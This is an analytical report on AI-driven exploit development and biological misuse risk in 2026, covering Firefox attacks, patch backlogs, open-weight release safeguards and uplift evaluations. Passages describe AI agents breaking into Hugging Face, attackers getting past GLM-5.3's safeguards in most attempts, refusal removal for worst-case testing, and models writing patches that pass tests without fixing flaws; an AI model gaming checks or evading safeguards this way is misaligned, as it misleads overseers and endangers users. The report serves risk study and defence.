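The obvious remedy is to deliver fixes faster, and browser developers had begun to do so before Epoch AI published its results. By June, Mozilla was releasing its small updates between major versions roughly weekly instead of monthly. Major versions have also come faster since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Chrome also updates every week.

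All six versions that GLM-5.3 broke into came out on the faster schedule, about every seven days on average. Weekly updates therefore don't stop this kind of attack, but they limit its value. For the fixes in Anthropic's study, the median gap before release was 19 days, so an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could have used it for 17. With a seven-day gap, the attacker would have five days, and keeping a working exploit all year would mean paying for about 52 of them, or $52,000 at Epoch AI's price. Even if every fix reached users in a day, the fastest attempt would have left half a day to use the exploit.

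Ament and colleagues also advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla is moving in this direction. It has resumed withholding the tests that accompany a fix until the release, because they can reveal how the flaw works. It also plans to stagger its fixes so that flaws in different layers of the browser's defenses are never exposed together. An attacker who learned half of an attack from the published code would then still have to find the other half alone.

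However, GLM-5.3 has already done that. The second flaw in the recent attacks was unpublished, and Mozilla had missed it during months of searching its own code with stronger models. Staggering will help only to the extent that such flaws are rare, and it has no start date yet. Testing also limits how fast a browser can ship, and Mozilla's Bobby Holley says new versions need several days of it. The number of fixes makes this harder, since each one needs testing and may give an attacker a clue. Firefox 159 alone had 167 security patches, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

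Mythos Preview's Windows exploits show that hiding source code offers less protection than it used to. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can write similar exploits, but it expects the threat to grow as those models improve.

Browsers are also among the easiest programs to update. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of the Windows computers a company manages with it, and forces a restart only on day 11. Cornelißen reports that updates for routers and phones often take weeks or months, and that the Epoch AI researchers are especially worried about these devices. If a router exploit also cost $1,000, which nobody has shown, that money could buy an attacker several months, compared with five days against Firefox.

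## Claude Mythos Preview's restricted release and the arrival of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox even though Mozilla had spent the spring fixing flaws with help from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could do this kind of work before attackers had a similar model. In late September, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 was such a model. The months between the two releases are close to a natural experiment, an event that researchers can study as an experiment although nobody designed it as one. There is no control group, so we can't tell how many flaws defenders would have fixed without the restriction, but we can see roughly how many they had found and fixed by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

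### A window of 143 days

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected defenders | 0 |
| June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 55 to 84 |
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| August 28 | GLM-5.3's weights are due | 143 |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its analysis of GLM-5.3 | 175 |

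*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) gives the same April date, and CAISI gives the same June date for GLM-5.2. Axios reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai released them after two weeks of evaluation. The 143-day gap should therefore be accurate to within a few days. It equals 4.7 months, which is within AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months and shorter than Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months.

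Anthropic changed its policy during this period. In May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. In June it released Fable 5 to the public, relying on the classifiers that pass risky hacking requests to a weaker model.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on June 23 that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. GLM-5.2 had come out a week earlier. Any such delay gives defenders waiting for access less time to use the models before unguarded ones catch up.

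Some defenders had more than 143 days. For example, Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of Firefox flaws in February. But most organizations had no access to Mythos Preview in its first weeks, when Anthropic had only about 50 partners.

The end date is debatable too. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could change more than the best exploit builder. By that standard the window closed on June 16, after 70 days. But security consultant Jason Baker said that month, in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that hackers' skill at using AI had not caught up with their wish to use it.

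### How close GLM-5.3 came

Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, said that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on the guarded Claude models.

GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview have similar scores on ExploitBench, which measures how well models build exploits. Building exploits is only one part of hacking, so Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, makes a broader claim than the evidence supports.

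Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site whose summaries are written by AI agents, reports that Anthropic put the cost of a reliable Chrome attack built by the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash at $20.40. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly $100,000 that Epoch AI spent on failed attempts to break into Chrome with GLM-5.3. The two efforts probably differed in scope. A cost of $20.40 would be plausible for one successful run against a known flaw in part of the browser, if the figure excludes failed runs.

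Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper ones, and evidence that a rival's safeguards are weak helps it keep customers. GLM-5.3's arrival also supports Anthropic's case for having restricted Mythos Preview. But telling customers that a cheap rival nearly matches one of its best-known models isn't obviously good for sales. Anthropic had newer models to sell by September, so the admission did it less harm than it would have in April.

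Two evaluators that don't share Anthropic's commercial interest mostly support the claim about exploits. Twelve days before Anthropic's analysis, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice the exploit ability of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞.

The evidence is weaker for whole intrusions. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 completed few of Irregular's attack scenarios and still trailed the leading models. Mythos Preview may therefore have had no unguarded equivalent for this work until early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI has since found it comparable to Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview went at most seven months without an unguarded equivalent for network attacks.

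### Ten thousand flaws

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for giving defenders its strongest models. According to Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

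Outsiders can't check the total. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objects that Anthropic released no details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic says that describing unfixed flaws would endanger users. This is reasonable for any single flaw, but it makes the most impressive figure the hardest to verify.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by May in the company's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as both real and high or critical. If the unchecked ones are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 meet both criteria.

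Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, tend to rate the flaws lower. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude called 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security company that has followed Glasswing since its launch.)

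### Firefox as the best case

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what a well-staffed organization could do with early access. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March.

| Source of the bugs fixed in April | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
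| Mythos Preview, fixed in other versions | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fixes. The software around the model also contributed. Mozilla had built a system for finding, sorting and tracking bugs with the older Opus 4.6, and switched to Mythos Preview once the system worked.

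Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. It gives this rating to bugs that might be exploitable with enough effort, and usually doesn't build an exploit to find out, so the figure isn't a count of prevented attacks. Taking over Firefox normally requires chaining several bugs.

More than 100 people contributed code to this work, but GLM-5.3 still broke into six Firefox versions that autumn. Hundreds of fixes can make an attack more expensive without making it impossible, since an attacker needs only one working exploit chain. Mozilla also learned that, besides fixing bugs one by one, it can change the browser's design to protect against bugs that nobody has found yet. Its logs showed many attempts by the AI models to escape Firefox's protective sandbox along a route that an earlier design change had closed.

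### Why the counts of fixes disagree

Open-source projects with fewer staff than Mozilla fixed a much smaller share of the flaws reported to them. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866.

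The 217 fixes shouldn't be compared with the 10,000 flaws, because they come from different software. The 10,000 are in partners' own products, while the ledger covers only what Anthropic finds in open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German response to VulnCheck, points out that the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Mozilla alone fixed more Mythos Preview findings in one month than the ledger showed after seven months.

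Even for open-source software, 217 is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a dashboard of totals, which on the same date showed 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. VulnCheck's two figures add up to 5,083, so both counts cover essentially the same findings. The gap probably exists because Anthropic doesn't reveal a finding's details in the ledger until its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. Garrity, who found a similar mismatch in September, suspects careless bookkeeping instead.

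The trend depends heavily on the count one uses. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and November and called the numbers "damning", but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period.

VulnCheck also seems to have misread the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for VulnCheck's worry. If other people can find the same flaws independently, some attackers probably can too.

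VulnCheck's other main criticism is that Glasswing produced only 442 CVEs (public identifiers for known flaws), about 0.5% of the year's total. That count understates the work because one CVE can cover many bugs. For example, Mozilla used three CVEs to cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150.

Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which VulnCheck cites as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the restriction, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

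### Reports grew faster than repairs

Readers can use the dashboard and Garrity's September review to follow the open-source work over time. The September figures are the closest to August 28, when the 143 days ended.

| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |

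The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted by Openwall (2026), a security project. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had patched a little over 400 flaws and had roughly 1,900 others waiting. More than 23,000 candidate flaws had not reached them.

After May, about 100 patches arrived each month, both before and after early September, while reports of flaws rose from about 200 a month to well over 1,000. At 100 patches a month, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws that were still unpatched in November would take almost four years.

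That is too pessimistic, since many of the latest reports were only weeks old and some need no fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the independent check that the others received. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that 19 of the first 34 Stenberg examined weren't security flaws, six were confirmed but minor, and the other nine were undecided.

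This rate measures something different from the dashboard's 94.2%, which is the share of reviewed findings it lists as real. Anthropic counts a finding as real if an outside firm confirms the bug, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. As curl's maintainer, Stenberg judged whether each report described a security flaw in curl. His judgment is more useful for estimating how much safer users are.

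### The cost of a fix

*Bugonomics* is the name that *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* gives to the economics of finding and fixing flaws. Its cost model explains why repairs don't speed up when discovery does. Slightly simplified:

**cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking + preparing the fix + reviewing and releasing it) / (candidates × share that are genuine)**

Each item in the first bracket is the total cost of that stage. In an invented example, an AI model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $10 each, and half are genuine. Checking each candidate takes a specialist one hour, at $100 an hour. Each genuine flaw then takes four hours to fix and another four to review and release.

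| Stage | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Finding 1,000 candidates | $10,000 |
| Checking them | $100,000 |
| Preparing 500 fixes | $200,000 |
| Reviewing and releasing 500 fixes | $200,000 |
| Total | $510,000 |

Each fix costs $1,020, of which $1,000 is for human work and $20 is for the AI's. Making the AI's work free would save 2%, while halving the human work would save 49%.

An attacker must find a flaw and turn it into an exploit but, unlike a maintainer, doesn't need to write a fix that keeps the software working for everyone else. Making flaws easier to find can therefore save attackers a larger share of their total work than it saves maintainers.

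Anthropic has the same bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service for projects that want their code searched. Maintainers who use it check the findings themselves, which shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to people who were already short of time. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

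AI can also write fixes for the flaws it finds, which might remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this with ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program's behavior unchanged. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Tests on six deliberately difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine ones, and newer models may do better. But a patch that only appears to work is dangerous because people stop looking for the problem.

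Companies have patched their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic sold to ordinary businesses. Open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process. It is unknown how well the 2,100 patches would do in a test like Mierczuk and colleagues'.

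### Time to install

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, but the fix protects people only after they install it. According to the dashboard, users may not have installed the fixes widely. There is no public count of how many computers had them by August 28.

Under the usual disclosure schedule, 143 days leave little slack. The finder normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. If Anthropic reported a flaw on April 7 and the maintainer patched it in early July, just before the 90 days ran out, the customary 45 days for users to update would end around August 20, eight days before GLM-5.3's weights were due. For a flaw reported in May and handled at the same pace, the update period would end after that date.

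Many fixes come sooner. In May, Anthropic reported that high and critical flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That figure was bound to be low because it counted only finished repairs, and most of the slow ones were still unfinished six weeks after Anthropic announced the program.

### Whether defenders needed Mythos Preview

AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security tools, argues that small open models with good tooling can find bugs similar to those Mythos Preview finds. According to Axios, the company also claimed in June that its own system already outperformed Mythos in several tests. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If AISLE and Schneier are right, attackers had comparable tools for finding flaws all along, and the restriction kept a useful product from defenders for little benefit.

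Good evidence supports part of this. Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown flaws in Firefox before Mozilla had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. The comparison of bug-finding set-ups in which GLM-5.3 had the highest yield also supports AISLE's emphasis on tooling, although GLM-5.3 is neither small nor from April.

One reply to AISLE's objection is that spotting a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole project, so a small model's success depends on how much help it gets in choosing where to look. Another is that exploiting a flaw is a different task from finding one. In Anthropic's Firefox study, Mythos Preview was much further ahead of Opus 4.8 at building exploits than at triggering flaws. The objection is persuasive about discovery, where the restriction probably delayed attackers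 little, but less so about exploits, which were Anthropic's main reason for the restriction.

### Small defenders

Z.ai objects that restriction leaves small defenders without the tools large companies get. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how GLM-5.3 could give small defenders a cheaper way to search their systems for flaws. Z.ai launched a scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside the model. The company reported finding 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

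Z.ai also has a product to sell, but its complaint was fair for most of the 143 days. Glasswing began with organizations that build or maintain critical software, and a small company couldn't simply buy Mythos Preview. Anthropic widened access later. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged Glasswing with its verification program into three access tiers in October. OSS Scanner opened the same month, when anyone could already download GLM-5.3.

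Anthropic replies that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards give criminals the same help, although Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can benefit defenders. Who gains more depends on who can act on a finding first. A small company with someone to repair its code may gain a lot from a cheap scanner. A volunteer project with forty unread reports gains very little from another, while an attacker with the same scanner needs only one unfixed flaw.

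## Protections that open-weight developers tried

In 2026, two Chinese developers tried to limit the misuse of models they were about to publish. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights and put safeguards around the hosted model. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful for hacking.

### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and promised the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and more work on the safeguards. In Reuters, Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety for such a delay. Selected partners got access first. Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, screened requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks.

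Most of these protections work only while Z.ai runs the model:

| Protection | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Early access for selected partners | Over |
| Sensitive functions for verified users only | Gone, unless the published model is weaker |
| Screening of requests | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds their own |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Gone, with the same exception |
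| Trained refusals | Still there, but removable |

Axios reports that when Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the public weights. The published model doesn't seem weaker. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, and Japan's AI Safety Institute got about 52% in October.

The remaining protection is the model's own refusals, and Z.ai's were weak to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. GLM-5.3 does refuse some requests, but in Anthropic's tests its safeguards held about a third of the time at best. No safeguard interfered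 with Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, even on Z.ai's own service, where the screening and monitoring should have applied. GLM-5.3 was therefore close to unguarded even for people who never downloaded it.

### What eleven days could achieve

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on August 25, three days early, according to the Italian site noze. That made the delay eleven days and shortened the window between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 from 143 days to 140. Moonshot had also taken eleven days to publish Kimi K3's weights in July, apparently without a safety reason. It took about twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose release TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5. Z.ai's safety delay was therefore no longer than Moonshot's ordinary gap between releasing a hosted version and publishing the weights.

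In eleven days, a well-staffed partner can search its own code and ship its most urgent fixes. A company that updates its software weekly, as Mozilla does, would ship one round of fixes, perhaps two. Open-source projects would get much less done. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published its list of over 2,400 flaws alongside the announcement. Maintainers were patching about 100 of Anthropic's reports a month at the time, a pace that would fix about 36 flaws in eleven days.

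It is also a short time for testing. CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released, and Japan's institute needed a second round of tests to get a realistic score from GLM-5.3. A developer knows its own model better and can work faster, but any weakness it finds after release stays in the copies people already have.

The delay may not have covered the whole model family. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had already released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash when the full model's weights were apparently still due. Anthropic later reported using Flash to build a Chrome attack.

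### Moonshot's data removal

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more post-training. Much of that was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased. Z.ai similarly wrote on its Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

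Moonshot traced the skill to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between the original training and post-training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploit development. The model gets the source code and compiled version of a program, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the program's protections switched on. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

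These scores count success within three attempts, so they have to be converted before they can go into the cost formula. Assume that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent. A model that succeeds with probability *p* per attempt then fails three times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³. If it solves a share *s* of the tasks within three attempts:

**p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3)**

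The last column uses an invented price of $100 per attempt for every model:

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Success rate per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 54% | $184 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 43% | $235 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% | About $790 |

On these assumptions, removing the data raised the cost per success by about 28%. (Dividing one raw score by the other would give only 12%.) Someone with $300 could still pay for three attempts, but would have an 81% chance of an exploit instead of 90.5%. If costs fall 13-fold per year, that decline would cancel a 28% increase in about five weeks. Even with the data removed, the cost per success was less than a third of what it had been with Kimi K3 three months earlier.

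Real tasks vary in difficulty, which affects which attackers the removal hinders. If a model either always solved a task or never did, the removal would have made about a tenth of the tasks impossible and changed nothing on the other tasks the model could solve. An attacker who can use any flaw would hardly notice, but the removal might completely stop one who needs a particular flaw.

The removal may not have had an effect. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. If the test was that size, the version with the removal solved two fewer tasks, which could easily be chance. The scores also fit a test of 42 or 63 tasks, which would make chance a less likely explanation. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot released only one of the two versions.

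Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open weights from advancing the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it maintained that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But those closed models have safeguards, so K3.1 Pro's marginal misuse risk should be measured against other open-weight models instead. It adds little to them on Moonshot's test, where V4.1-Flash did slightly better. It probably adds more on network attacks, because AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5 despite the removal.

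### Filtering biology

Earlier research on biology found a much larger effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had removed documents on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge useful for both legitimate research and weapons.

A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents and flagged the rest. In one version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In another, for the last part of training, a small AI classifier checked them and kept the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

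The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Filtering lowered the scores about as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Legitimate biologists would presumably lose some useful knowledge, but the researchers didn't set out to measure that loss.

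Filtering helped most when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, over ten times as much as the other safeguards. That is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, so the result doesn't rule out that a well-funded group could restore the knowledge with more training. The filtered models could also use dangerous knowledge supplied to them, for example through a search tool, and no defense in the study stopped every kind of attack.

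Moonshot tried a related idea a year later on a model with about 400 times as many parameters, and the effect was much smaller. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the start, while K3.1 Pro inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned in its original training. Another is that Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint, so the model needed less prior knowledge.

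Filtering also looks more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data without making a model worse at accounting. Exploiting a software flaw, however, takes a lot of ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot kept on purpose because customers pay for it, and it is hard to build a model that can repair software but can't attack it. Multiple-choice tests of small models are weak evidence, though, of how much a filtered frontier model could help someone do harm.

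### Benefits that depend on the same permanence

Although these protections do little, AISI lists several benefits of publishing the weights. An organization can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how the missing documents affect a model.

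Defenders may need an open-weight model to respond to an attack. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 because safeguards had kept the leading US models from helping. Anthropic's verification program exists partly for such cases, but a company that hasn't already enrolled would have little time to wait for approval during an attack. Moonshot argues for a less urgent use, in which teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

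The main objection is that nobody can take back a model after its release. AISI says releasing models with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Z.ai's Hugging Face page lists 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three that others had trained further. Many of those downloads may be repeats by the same users, but deleting the page would not remove the model from circulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the warning doesn't depend on that rivalry.

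AISI worries that developers can't withdraw open weights after release, but it also lists this permanence as a benefit. Because Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.3, both a hospital and a criminal can build on it without the risk of losing access.

The risk from a particular release can still shrink as developers fix the flaws the model can exploit and stronger open-weight models overtake it. But the same weights can become more dangerous as people build better software around them. Japan's second round of tests showed how much that software matters. An open-weight developer therefore has to judge before release what its model will be able to do with tools that don't exist yet. If Anthropic misjudges this for a closed model, it can tighten its classifiers the next day.

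## Biology, where a model's answer is only part of the task

In 2025, developers of closed models added protections against biological misuse before there was good evidence that a chatbot could help a novice in a laboratory. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter safety designation. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology, a label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

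Anthropic's own trials of uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have a model, contributed to Opus 4's designation, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Those trials tested plans on paper. The same paper lists an Anthropic laboratory trial that found no evidence of uplift, but it had eight participants and could easily have missed an effect.

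The other reason was that companies could no longer reassure people by pointing out that their models scored below experts on biology tests (METR, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

### What the tests measure

The cheapest tests to run ask factual questions. Troubleshooting questions are harder because they describe a failed experiment and ask for the likely cause, which experts often know from experience rather than from textbooks. Most of these tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so any conclusion about weapons is an inference.

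SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote several of the most widely used tests. In its usual format, a model sees four to ten statements and must pick out every correct one, with no partial credit. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand, so experts' scores of 20% to 35% are better than they look. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and help from coworkers.

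Other tests measure only how often a model refuses. A model can refuse a question it could have answered correctly, or confidently give a wrong answer, so refusal rates and accuracy scores have to be read separately.

Finally, trials with people measure what a novice can do with a model's help. Of these tests, they come closest to the real concern, but they also take by far the longest.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

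In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, after trying to find out how dangerous others could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed the model's refusals and then trained it further to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

Refusals and accuracy need separate scores because a model can score zero by refusing questions it could answer correctly. On one test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

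The researchers compared the modified version with o3, also without refusals, and with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the modified version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the other open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. For example, it was about level with Kimi K2 on hands-on laboratory know-how. It was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory instructions, but still worse than human experts.

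On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. (Kimi K2 came out too late for these tests.)

Wallace and colleagues did not calculate a lag, but the release dates give an estimate. OpenAI released o3 in mid-April 2025 and gpt-oss in early August, so open weights were a little under four months behind o3 on SecureBio's tests and further behind on OpenAI's. DeepSeek R1-0528 came out only six weeks after o3 and scored within a few points of it on SecureBio's tests. The researchers gave it no extra training, which might have closed the gap, so the true lag could have been shorter than four months.

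Two things made that short lag less worrying at the time. OpenAI rated o3 below its High level, so open-weight models had nearly caught up with a model that the company did not yet think needed its strictest safeguards. The study included no comparison with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI did treat as High. Making the modified gpt-oss also took OpenAI's best training methods, data that required expertise to collect, and an assumed computing budget in the millions of dollars. No low-resource actor could have made it, although anyone could have used a copy if OpenAI had published one.

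The study also tested whether more computing at the time of use would help, by having the model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Scores did not improve. A hacker can often make up for a weak model by trying again, because software can check each attempt, but checking a biology answer usually requires doing the experiment.

### Open-weight models in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the best open-weight models answered most biology questions. In its July assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the US models with all their public safeguards on, so it compared the products as people can use them.

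CAISI scored detail in this test by counting how many of the expected keywords an answer contained. The test did not measure accuracy, and a wrong answer can contain every keyword. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to an earlier closed model for general ability and hacking, but not for biology.

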